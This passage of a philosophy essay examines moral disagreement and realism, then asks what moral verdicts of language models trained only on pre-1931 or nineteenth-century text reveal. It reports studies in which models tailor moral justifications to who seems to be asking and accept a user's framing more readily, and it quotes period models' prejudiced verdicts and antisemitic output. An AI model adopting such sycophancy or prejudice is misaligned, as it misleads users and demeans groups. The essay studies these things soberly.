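Human moral judgments also conflict, sometimes about cases as simple as Harman's burning cat. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Richard Brandt described how Hopi children in the American Southwest caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one informant told him. "Nobody objects to this." In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt also described a game from the same region called the chicken pull. The players buried a live chicken in sand up to its neck, and riders tried to snatch it out as they passed, then fought over the pieces.

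Most of Brandt's readers would have condemned both practices. He wanted to know whether the Hopi disagreed with these readers about right and wrong, or only about the facts.

A list of strange customs cannot answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* notes Brandt's 1952 warning that bare information about differences in moral opinion would not help. The Greek historian Herodotus gives a famous example of such a difference. Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and some Indians what would persuade them to burn theirs. Both groups were horrified. But they may have agreed that children must honour their dead parents, and differed only about how to do it.

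Brandt therefore looked for a factual belief that would explain the Hopi attitude to animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, his informants believed neither that animals feel no pain nor that they are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. He could find no other factual belief that plausibly explained the attitude. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", and that people sometimes judge a thing differently even when they believe the same things about it.

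### Limits of Brandt's evidence

Brandt could rule out only the explanations he thought of. His evidence also concerned what adults tolerated, which is not the same as what they would judge permissible after consideration. A parent may think a child's game is cruel but not worth a quarrel. Many white Americans of the time shot birds for sport, so the two groups may have differed less than the comparison suggests.

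The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues more generally that practices and remarks have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both parties to a disagreement are talking about the same thing. But if she is right, realists can't use anthropology to show that cultures agree either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her too pessimistic about what careful interviews can establish.

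A realist could also say that Brandt's informants knew that birds feel pain but had never vividly imagined it. Brink requires such imagination for considered moral judgments. Boyd thinks people normally find out how others are faring partly through sympathy, the capacity to imagine oneself in another's situation, so someone without it has something like a perceptual deficit. This explanation might be right, but it needs support beyond the verdict it is supposed to explain, such as evidence that the informants also misjudged when an animal was in pain.

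### Readings and verdicts

Scientists with rival theories can usually agree on a description of what they observe, and that description often helps to show which theory is better. Tycho and Kepler disagreed about whether the sun orbits the earth, but their drawings of the dawn would have matched. Similarly, someone who denied that atoms exist would have counted the same number of grains as Perrin.

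Brandt and his informants could also fall back on a shared description, since they agreed about the string, the rough play, the pain and the dead bird. They still disagreed about whether anyone should object. If the moral verdict is the observation, people with different moral outlooks make different observations of the same case. The shared description could be treated as the observation instead, but it does not seem to favour either side.

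Scientists' observations also conflict sometimes, as they did over Pettersson's flashes. But Chadwick found a way to show who was wrong, and nobody knows how to do anything similar for the verdict about the birds.

Boyd would reject the first way of describing the case because he thinks moral intuitions are trained judgments, not observations. Under his theory of goodness, we should observe how people's needs are met. Since his list contains only human needs, we would observe the children who play with the birds, not the birds.

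Critics of realism combine this contrast with three claims about disagreement. The first two are that people disagree about a great deal and that their disagreements last. The third and most ambitious is that some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and had no stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreements radical.

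### How much people disagree

Suppose two people each judge whether 100 acts are wrong, and they disagree about 40 of them. If every question has a correct answer, exactly one of them is mistaken in each of those 40 cases, so they have made at least 40 mistakes in 200 judgments. In general:

average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of cases in dispute)/2

Here the limit is 80%. If the two people are equally accurate, and as good at recognizing permissible acts as wrong ones, a verdict of "wrong" from either has a likelihood ratio of at most 80/20, or 4. If they disagreed about half the cases, the limit would be 75% and the ratio could still be as high as 3. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate moral judgments can be, but even a lot of it does not show that they are worthless. People with the same upbringing can agree without being accurate, and so can language models trained on much the same text.

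The amount of disagreement also depends heavily on which cases we count. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody. This agreement is impressive, but it concerns broad kinds of conduct, so we cannot infer from it what people think when a duty to a relative conflicts with a duty to a neighbour.

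The largest source of data on conflicts between values is an online survey about driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Overall, people strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a group of largely Latin American ones. The participants were volunteers with internet access, so they were not representative of their countries, and they had to choose even if they thought neither option was better.

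Mark Alfano would expect differences in strength. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book on moral psychology reports his view that most supposedly fundamental disagreements between cultures come from ignorance of the facts or from different weightings of shared values. That may be true, but people who weigh shared values differently can still disagree seriously. Two people may both value the lives of the young and the old, yet give the car opposite instructions. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, also rejects explaining disputes away on the grounds that the parties share the same values.

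Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, accepts that people disagree rather little about morality and argues that this counts against realism, because we would expect more disagreement if there were moral facts independent of our minds. Other critics of realism argue that we would expect less disagreement than we find. To use the amount of disagreement as evidence, we would need to know how probable that amount is if realism is true and if it is false, and neither side has a good way to estimate these probabilities.

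### Why disagreements last

Scientific disputes tend to end as evidence accumulates, while many moral disputes seem permanent. Critics infer that there are no moral facts to discover, or that our methods do not discover them. But people had argued about atoms for more than two thousand years before Perrin's experiments helped settle the question. We can infer little from the length of a dispute unless we know whether the people involved had the means to settle it.

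Boyd argues that people have often lacked the means to settle moral disputes. Many depend on difficult factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters murderers or whether God has forbidden something. He believes that agreement on all non-moral questions, including religious ones, would end almost all moral disagreement about ordinary life. Moral traditions also began with different partial truths, lived through different social experiments and suffered different distortions. Two traditions may therefore be unable to settle a question using only the beliefs and methods they now share, even though the question has an answer. One of them, or a later tradition that learns from both, could eventually discover it.

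Class interest is one of these distortions. Boyd compares moral argument with the psychology of intelligence, where he thinks class interests determined the content of many papers. The word "intelligence" in those papers still referred to something real. Claims that black people lacked intelligence could help justify their position in society only because readers already knew the trait from other contexts. A similar explanation fits the slaveholders' books about happy slaves, but it fits Brandt's case much less well because Hopi adults had little to gain from children's games with birds.

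Brink thought that coherentist reasoning could in principle resolve genuine moral disputes, and added that many people have not thought systematically about their moral beliefs. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to despair of agreement, because people have pursued moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time.

These replies show that lasting disagreement is compatible with moral facts, but Mackie explained it without appealing to them. He thought moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously rather than the other way round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this explanation is compatible with moral facts, so it cannot by itself refute realism. But if it accounts for people's agreements as well as their disagreements, it removes a reason to be a realist.

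Boyd accepts that a realist must explain how people are in contact with moral facts and why they so often go wrong. He also sees how a critic could use disagreement against these explanations. When experts hold many competing theories of a subject, we should usually be less confident in any one of them. Boyd's account of moral error relies on one disputed theory of goodness, so the disagreement it is meant to explain is also a reason to doubt it. He observes that rival moral theories would support similar accounts of many errors. This helps with cases such as slavery, but not with cases where the theories disagree about who is in error.

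Realists also reply that the critics' reasoning would apply to philosophical questions, since philosophers disagree about causation, free will and whether there are moral facts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. If lasting disagreement among competent people showed that a question had no true answer, the critics' own position on realism would not be true.

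### Disagreement about agreed facts

None of this helps if people would still disagree after correcting all their mistakes. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some people probably would. Their main example came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found a culture of honour among white men in the American South. In this culture, a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary, to keep his reputation for strength.

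In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a fictional job applicant. In one version he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other version he had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers received 112 replies. Southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

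In another experiment, an actor bumped into and insulted some white male students at the University of Michigan. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in southerners who were insulted and 40% in southerners who weren't. Among northerners, they rose by about 35% in those who were insulted and 40% in those who weren't. The hormone measurements show that southerners took the insult more seriously, but not that they thought violence was right. The letters are better evidence of a moral difference, though Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, point out that an employer may be more willing to forgive a killing without thinking it more permissible.

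Doris and Plakias doubt that the difference comes from bias, irrationality or ignorance. Both groups know what an insult is, and southern employers had nothing to gain from sympathy for a stranger. But a naturalist could use Nisbett and Cohen's explanation. They trace the culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where thieves could easily drive off a family's animals and the authorities offered little protection, so a reputation for violence helped keep the herd safe. Boyd could say that the code once met a real need and has outlived the conditions that made it useful. Some southerners might give it up if they saw clearly that it now gets people killed over insults. Others might answer that honour is worth the risk, and they would not be making a factual mistake.

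Doris and Plakias's other main example resembles the surgeon's case. After a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence, the authorities frame an innocent man because many people will die in riots unless someone is punished at once. In a study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, unpublished at the time, American students of European descent tended to say the authorities had acted wrongly, while Chinese students tended to say the authorities had acted rightly and the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, including whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

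Other studies have found that features of moral judgment many philosophers take for granted vary across cultures. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser reported in 2010 that rural Maya in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful actions more severely than failures to act that caused the same harm, whereas nearby urban Maya and Western internet users did. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. Whether someone had meant to do harm strongly affected people's judgments in some of these societies, including both Western ones, but had little or no effect in others.

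Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, replies that such studies mostly record unexamined judgments. People pick up the norms of their community and apply them quickly, without conscious reasoning. Many condemn sex between consenting adult siblings, for example, but cannot say what is wrong with it. If reflective equilibrium is the way to find out about morality, disagreement among people who have not used it does not show whether they would still disagree after using it. Fitzpatrick concludes only that Doris and Plakias have more work to do, and leaves open whether the studies count against realism.

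This reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to treat intuitions as evidence. If unexamined judgments mostly reflect local norms, a Chinese student and an American student begin reflective equilibrium with different judgments. Each may revise their beliefs carefully and still end up with a different coherent view. The random killer is an extreme example of the same problem.

### What philosophers disagree about

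Leiter thinks disagreements among philosophers are the best evidence against moral realism, because philosophers have spent longer than most people trying to make their moral beliefs coherent. Bourget and Chalmers's survey allows a rough check. The remaining respondents to each question were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other answer.

| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
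|---|---|---|
| Switch case | Divert the trolley: 63% | Do not divert it: 13% |
| Footbridge case | Do not push: 56% | Push: 22% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible: 82% | Impermissible: 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible: 75% | Permissible: 18% |
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible: 48% | Impermissible: 45% |

Most of these philosophers work in English-speaking or Western universities, so their agreement on abortion and capital punishment may partly reflect a shared culture. Their disagreements are harder to explain that way.

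Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that disagreement of this kind can prevent people from having moral knowledge. On her view, you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to disputes such as those about eating meat and capital punishment, but allows us to discount someone whose view hardly anyone shares. By that standard, a vegetarian philosopher probably does not know that eating meat is wrong, and an opponent of capital punishment is in a somewhat better position. Even if McGrath is right that people do not currently know the answers to these moral questions, the questions may still have answers.

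### Questions with no definite answer

Boyd also explains why some disagreements survive careful thought. On his view, goodness is a cluster of goods without exact boundaries, so some statements about it are neither true nor false. He thinks the main moral theories are mistaken because they are designed to give almost every question a definite answer. In ordinary life, what promotes one human good usually promotes others, so theories that weigh these goods differently still imply similar judgments and differ mainly in contrived cases.

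The survey partly fits this prediction, because philosophers were more divided about pushing a man off a footbridge than about abortion. But they were most evenly divided about eating meat, which most people do every day. Boyd's theory would predict disagreement here only because it leaves out animals. Links between human goods will not reconcile rival answers about how much an animal's suffering counts against a human being's pleasure.

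Don Loeb and others object that the moral questions people argue about most fiercely do not look like borderline cases. Someone who understands "bald" and sees a man with thinning hair does not insist that he is bald, or that he isn't. Competent philosophers who faced a moral question with no answer should likewise notice that it has none and stop arguing. Boyd can reply that they have not noticed because their theories lead them to expect an answer. This is possible, but it has the awkward implication that philosophers on both sides, despite their trained judgment, have misunderstood the kind of question they are discussing.

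### Moral Twin Earth

So far, both sides have assumed that people who disagree about what is right are talking about the same thing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons questioned whether Boyd is entitled to this assumption. In papers from the early 1990s, they imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to guide their actions and to praise and blame one another. Suppose that on Earth the use of "right" is regulated by what produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is regulated by rules that forbid certain acts whatever the results.

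On Boyd's theory of reference, "right" would then refer to different properties on the two planets, because different things regulate its use. If an Earthling said it was right for the surgeon to kill one patient to save five, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth said it was not, both could be speaking the truth. They would be like two people who disagree about whether a bank is a good place to keep money, when one of them means a riverbank. Horgan and Timmons think this description is plainly wrong, because the Earthling and the visitor seem to have a real moral disagreement.

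Some realists answer that the two disagree about which property people should use the word "right" for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "should" may also refer to different things on the two planets. Others say that the disagreement is a conflict of attitudes, since one of them wants the surgeon to operate and the other does not. Horgan and Timmons infer that if two people genuinely disagree, they mean the same thing by their words. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) examine this inference. If it fails, Boyd can accept that the disagreement is real without giving up his theory of reference. But, as with Street's imagined community that calls dominant males "good", he still cannot say that one side is right and the other wrong.

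Dogramaci (2021) argues that sceptics cannot use moral disagreement against the realist if some of the most influential theories of what determines the content of our thoughts are correct. On one such theory, we should interpret people in a way that makes most of their beliefs true. If a community's use of a word differed from our use of "wrong" in nearly every case, we would have little reason to translate it as "wrong", so there would be no disagreement to explain. This limits how widely people can disagree about morality, but they could still disagree about one difficult subject, such as the treatment of animals.

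Brandt's case raises the problem between two groups on Earth rather than on another planet. If human needs regulated both the Hopi word for "wrong" and the English one, then any of Brandt's readers who thought that the birds' pain was enough to make the game wrong were mistaken. If animals' pain helped to regulate only the English word, the Hopi and Brandt's readers were not contradicting each other. Boyd could avoid both results by adding animals' needs to his theory and arguing that they regulated both words, but Brandt's informants gave little evidence of that.

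### Which argument survives

Realists can answer the other two claims by pointing to ignorance, self-interest or lack of time, but not the claim that some disagreements would survive full information. Nobody has proved that claim, because nobody has studied people who knew everything relevant and had finished reflecting. But disagreements about the treatment of animals and the framing of the innocent man are good candidates, since people already seem to agree about who will suffer and differ about how much that matters, and it is hard to think of a further observation that would lead them to agree.

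Not every realist has to worry about this. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, defends irreducible moral truths and argues that disagreement does not undermine them. Disagreement is harder for Boyd to dismiss because he includes the reliability of ordinary moral reasoning in his definition of realism. He can defend its reliability on questions about feeding children or freeing slaves, where observations of human needs are relevant. On the treatment of the birds, he must either accept that there is no definite answer or explain whose training was at fault without relying on the verdict in dispute.

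Nearly every society shares some moral judgments, such as that parents should look after their children. Disagreement does not threaten these judgments, but Street's evolutionary argument still does.

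## Language models trained only on old text

Street argues that people would believe they have special duties to their children whether or not such duties exist. Nobody can rerun human evolution to find out what else people might have believed. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a small scale with language models, by choosing the text a model is trained on and examining the moral verdicts the trained model produces.

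### From predicted words to moral verdicts

A language model starts as a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are random at first. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages that people wrote. It might have to continue a sentence that begins "To strike a child in anger is". The model gives every possible token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. The procedure measures the model's error as surprise:

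surprise in bits = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the next word is "wrong" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the surprise is about 5.6 bits. Once the model gives it 50%, the surprise is 1 bit. The procedure doesn't depend on whether striking the child really was wrong, but a model that predicts human writing well has to predict what writers condemn and what reasons they give.

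After pretraining, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Then people, or another model, compare its answers, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. A model's distilled intuitions can come from any of these stages.

An early system called Delphi learned its verdicts more directly. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who released it in 2021 and published a journal version of the research in 2025, trained an existing language model on about 1.7 million human moral judgments, mostly about everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong, although nobody had programmed rules for such cases. The project drew on an early paper in which Rawls proposed looking for the principles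 behind the judgments of competent people. But if the people who supplied the training judgments had approved of cruelty to bears, Delphi would have learned to classify it as okay.

### A model from 1930

Current chatbots are harder to trace than Delphi, because their training text includes modern arguments on nearly every moral question. Training a model only on text from before a certain date excludes most of those arguments, and we can call the result a period model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

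To check talkie's training cutoff, researchers measured how well it predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times history feature. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, though leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models are about equally good at basic language understanding and arithmetic. If they gave different moral verdicts, the difference in their training texts would be the obvious explanation, although talkie's scanned sources also contain many transcription errors. Levine and colleagues compared the models only on standard benchmarks and programming, not on moral questions.

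The developers of talkie taught it to hold conversations using training examples they wrote from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables, and avoided modern chat transcripts. Etiquette manuals and fables contain many judgments about conduct, so this stage may have reinforced the moral outlook of the text talkie was first trained on.

### Twelve unfinished sentences

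Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, collected moral verdicts from talkie for an experiment whose plan they registered before gathering the data. They rewrote questions from long-running opinion surveys as unfinished sentences without moral words, so that the model had to supply the verdict. Small changes in wording affected the completions. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if it were about childbirth until they added "deliberately".

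The researchers asked first for a one-word judgment and then for a reason. They sampled each sentence 25 times and gave priority to the verdict that came up most often. Three of the results were:

| Subject | Talkie's verdict | Talkie's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty for murder | justifiable | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |
| Hitting a child who misbehaves | justifiable | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
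| Marriage between people of different races | unsuccessful | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |

The other nine sentences were about married women's paid work, contraception, euthanasia, abortion, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly gay teacher. On ten of the twelve subjects, talkie and gpt-5.5, a current model, were on opposite sides.

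That figure exaggerates how much the two models differ about morality in general. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, and they based four of the sentences on survey questions where public opinion had moved most. In 94 of 300 trial answers, gpt-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Talkie's answers were divided on euthanasia and on hitting children. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the training text, as a comparison with the modern twin could, because gpt-5.5 and talkie also differ in size and later training.

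We also cannot infer from talkie's verdicts what most people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's side with the majority in an early Gallup poll for eight of the sentences. The two matched on five, while a coin toss would match on four on average. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have changed since 1930, but people who wrote for publication were also not a representative sample of the population.

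The experiment had 240 participants, who tried to predict the verdicts of one of the two models and then talked to it. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind and honest. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those assigned to talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to the other model. Participants often pointed out to talkie that it endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that conflicted with that principle. A person who used reflective equilibrium would have to give up either the principle or the conflicting judgments.

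### Other languages and centuries

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. When Kocur prompted the two larger ones with a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", both produced antisemitic newspaper columns. One wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a population report that listed 700,000 foreign Jews in a province and, three lines away, gave the same province a total of 82,000.

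That prompt is likely to elicit prejudice, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings that named no group. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations. Kocur read a random 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests a rate of around 1% across all the continuations, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Modern models were little help in judging the rest, because when five of them applied Kocur's written criterion to 301 continuations, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was more than six times the lowest.

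*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

The most ambitious attempt to compare periods is *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which built two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and gave them a long questionnaire about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world. The models' views of the world generally differed more the further apart their centuries were, but their answers about basic moral concerns such as harm and loyalty hardly differed.

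Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history. That would fit the evidence that nearly all societies praise helping relatives and returning favours. But they made all these models by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from an enormous amount of modern text. A thirteenth-century model and a nineteenth-century one might agree about harm only because both still reflect that modern text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models captured historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

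### Harman's question about the corpus

Harman asked whether we need to assume that an act is wrong to explain why someone judges it wrong. The same question arises for talkie. We seem to need only the text it learned from and its later training to explain its verdict on interracial marriage. Hardly anyone today would add to this explanation that such marriages really were bad.

Verdicts that most of us share look different at first. Suppose talkie condemned the children who burned the cat. Sturgeon would ask whether it would have done so if the act had not been wrong. If cruelty were harmless, people would presumably have written about it differently, and talkie would have learned something else. A naturalist can therefore describe a chain of influence:

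moral facts → what happens to people and animals → what people write → the model's verdict

Harman would doubt the first link. But even if every link holds, the moral facts can affect the model's verdicts only through the corpus. A model retrained on the same text in the same way would give much the same verdicts whatever the moral facts were.

We can calculate how much evidence such a verdict provides. Suppose the writers of a period condemn 80% of wrong acts and 40% of permissible ones, so that their condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 2. A model trained on their work condemns 90% of what they condemn and 10% of what they accept, whether or not the acts are wrong. It will condemn 74% of wrong acts (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42% of permissible ones (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), which gives a ratio of about 1.8. Someone who doesn't know what the writers thought of an act can therefore learn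 a little from the model's verdict, but for someone who does know, the verdict has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

This calculation assumes that the model only repeats its sources, more or less accurately. Evidence from inside models bears on how moral categories arise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three models that had only been pretrained. It used linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates one kind of sentence from another. Six probes separated sentences about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity from neutral sentences on similar topics.

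Reblitz-Richardson then measured how similar the six directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Their average similarity was 0.26 in the smallest model, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral categories such as tense and topic. The model apparently represents the moral categories as distinct but related.

The psychological theory that supplied the categories predicts two groups: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together. The models showed no sign of this division. Their most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the corpus rather than the theory.

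This inference is plausible, but it rests on the mismatch with the theory, not on measurements of the corpus. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the statistical test could not have confirmed the predicted division even if it existed. The models also came from one family and learned from similar text. Running the same probes on talkie and its twin would be a better test because their training texts differ so much.

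At the start of the smallest model's training, the probes did no better than chance, and the six directions were almost unrelated. After 5,000 steps of training on ordinary text, with no labels showing which sentences were about morality, the probes were right 97% of the time and the average similarity between the directions had risen to 0.34. Earlier research reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models can form moral categories from text alone.

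Yakura and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the influence of text even more directly. Researchers would continue training talkie on text up to about 1950 in two versions, one without any text about the Second World War. If the two versions later gave different answers about, say, bombing cities, the text about the war would be the likely cause. Researchers can't make this comparison with people, because they can't raise the same child twice.

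### Dissenters, leaks and human upbringing

Writers of old texts disagreed on moral questions. John Stuart Mill argued for the equality of women in 1869, and by 1930 campaigners had been defending contraception in print for decades. A model that predicts text well has to be able to continue both Mill's argument and his opponents'. Taking only its most frequent verdict hides this variety. The corpus does explain the verdict, but the explanation is incomplete because the wording of the question also helps determine which writers the model will resemble.

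Talkie's corpus also contains material from after 1930, because some documents are misdated or include notes added later, and the model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its later training also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions, then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. After this training, a smaller version answered in the bulleted lists typical of chatbots.

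These influences would tend to pull talkie towards present-day opinion, so they probably do not explain why it disagreed with gpt-5.5. They may not have affected its twelve verdicts at all, because Yakura and colleagues write that the model they used to complete the sentences had no instruction tuning. They describe the model that participants talked to as tuned.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a stricter method to tune a period model. They built every training answer from a document published before the cutoff, using only words from that document and from a short list that included "the" and "this". Modern models still helped select the answers and write some of the questions.

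A defender of AI moral judgment can also point out that people are taught their morals. A child who grew up in 1930 among people who condemned interracial marriage would probably have condemned it too, and we could explain the verdict by the child's upbringing without mentioning any moral fact. If that kind of explanation makes talkie's verdicts worthless, it seems to make many of ours worthless too.

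But people also learn from things that no teacher selected. Talkie based its verdict on a factual claim, that differences of race prevent harmony in marriage. A person who believed this might move in next door to a happy interracial couple. Talkie can encounter such couples only in writing that has survived.

This difference is real but easy to overstate. Most of the people in Britain who signed petitions against slavery had never seen a plantation and relied on testimony, much of it printed. Text can contain observations of how people fared as well as verdicts on how they behaved, and a reader can use the observations to criticize the verdicts.

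### Reaching a conclusion the sources rejected

Whether a language model can do this too is a more important question than whether its first answer matches its sources. If Boyd is right about goodness, court records, medical reports and private letters from before 1931 contain a great deal of evidence about it, including evidence that their authors ignored. A model that reasoned well from this evidence should sometimes reach moral conclusions that most of its sources rejected. A proper test would have four steps:

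1. Choose conclusions that the corpus mostly rejects and that most people now accept, such as that there is nothing wrong with interracial marriage.
2. Remove the passages that defend these conclusions before training, so that the model cannot simply repeat a dissenter.
3. Ask the model to think the question through, without hinting at the answer.
4. Ask in the same way about conclusions that the corpus rejects and that people still reject, such as that it is fine to torture animals for fun.

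The fourth step matters because a model's moral answers can easily shift with who is asking and how they frame the question. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking. Training a model to argue better does not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. The model then committed to verdicts more readily and changed them less when the researchers reordered the options. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and became worse at matching fables to their morals. A period model that argued eloquently for racial equality might therefore argue just as eloquently for torture if the tone of the question encouraged it.

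Neither Levine and colleagues nor Yakura and colleagues gave talkie a test like this. The closest thing in these studies is a task in ProgressGym, which measures how near a model comes to the values of later centuries when it has information only about earlier ones. The methods that Qiu and colleagues tried on it extend trends. For each question, they recorded which of two answers a century's model preferred, as −1 or +1. In the simplest version:

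predicted preference = latest preference + (latest preference − previous preference)

If one century preferred the answer that accepts a practice (−1) and the next preferred the answer that rejects it (+1), the prediction is 1 + 2 = 3, an even stronger rejection. If every century so far accepted the practice, the prediction stays at −1, so the formula could not have predicted the first widespread rejection of slavery from centuries in which nearly everyone accepted it. A more complicated version did best with one training method, while copying the latest century did best with another. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They recognize that extending trends does not explain how new moral ideas arise, and suggest that AI systems capable of philosophical reasoning might do better.

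Period models may also misinterpret the question. Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. Like the astronomers who took Uranus for a star, it fitted something unfamiliar into the nearest category it had. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might do the same with a moral idea that nobody had yet put into words.

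Talkie may not reason well enough, even on ordinary questions, for a failure to be strong evidence. Levine and colleagues tested it on programming, which its sources had never described, by showing it some short programs and asking for new ones. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In its best result, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. If a model at this level failed to reach racial equality by argument, the cause might be its poor reasoning rather than its corpus.

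A success would be more informative. Suppose a stronger period model reached 60% of the once-unpopular conclusions that people now accept, and 20% of those they still reject. Its endorsement would then be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, that a conclusion is one people now accept. Lenman would rightly object that this only measures agreement with modern opinion, but the model could not have learned those conclusions from modern opinion. It would have to have reached them through something in the old evidence, or in the principles that the old writers professed but did not follow.

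## Ten language models that agree and the problem of double counting

Current chatbots, unlike period models, learned from text full of present-day moral opinion. Suppose someone describes an act to ten of them and all ten answer that it is wrong. These answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because the models all learned from human writing. In the earlier example, three unreliable witnesses were enough to make us fairly sure where a thief had hidden a necklace because they were independent.

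### From ten verdicts to one consensus

Suppose we start at odds of 1 to 1 that the act is wrong. The human consensus condemns the act with probability 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.2 if it is not. Each model, independently of the others, repeats the consensus with probability 0.95 and otherwise gives the opposite verdict.

A single model can condemn the act either by repeating a consensus that condemns it or by slipping when the consensus accepts it:

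chance of "wrong" if the act is wrong = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

chance of "wrong" if it is not = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

The likelihood ratio of one model's verdict is therefore 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35. The ratio for the consensus is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The verdict is slightly weaker evidence because the model sometimes misreports the consensus.

Someone who treated the ten verdicts as independent would multiply by the model's ratio ten times:

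(0.77/0.23)¹⁰ ≈ 177,000

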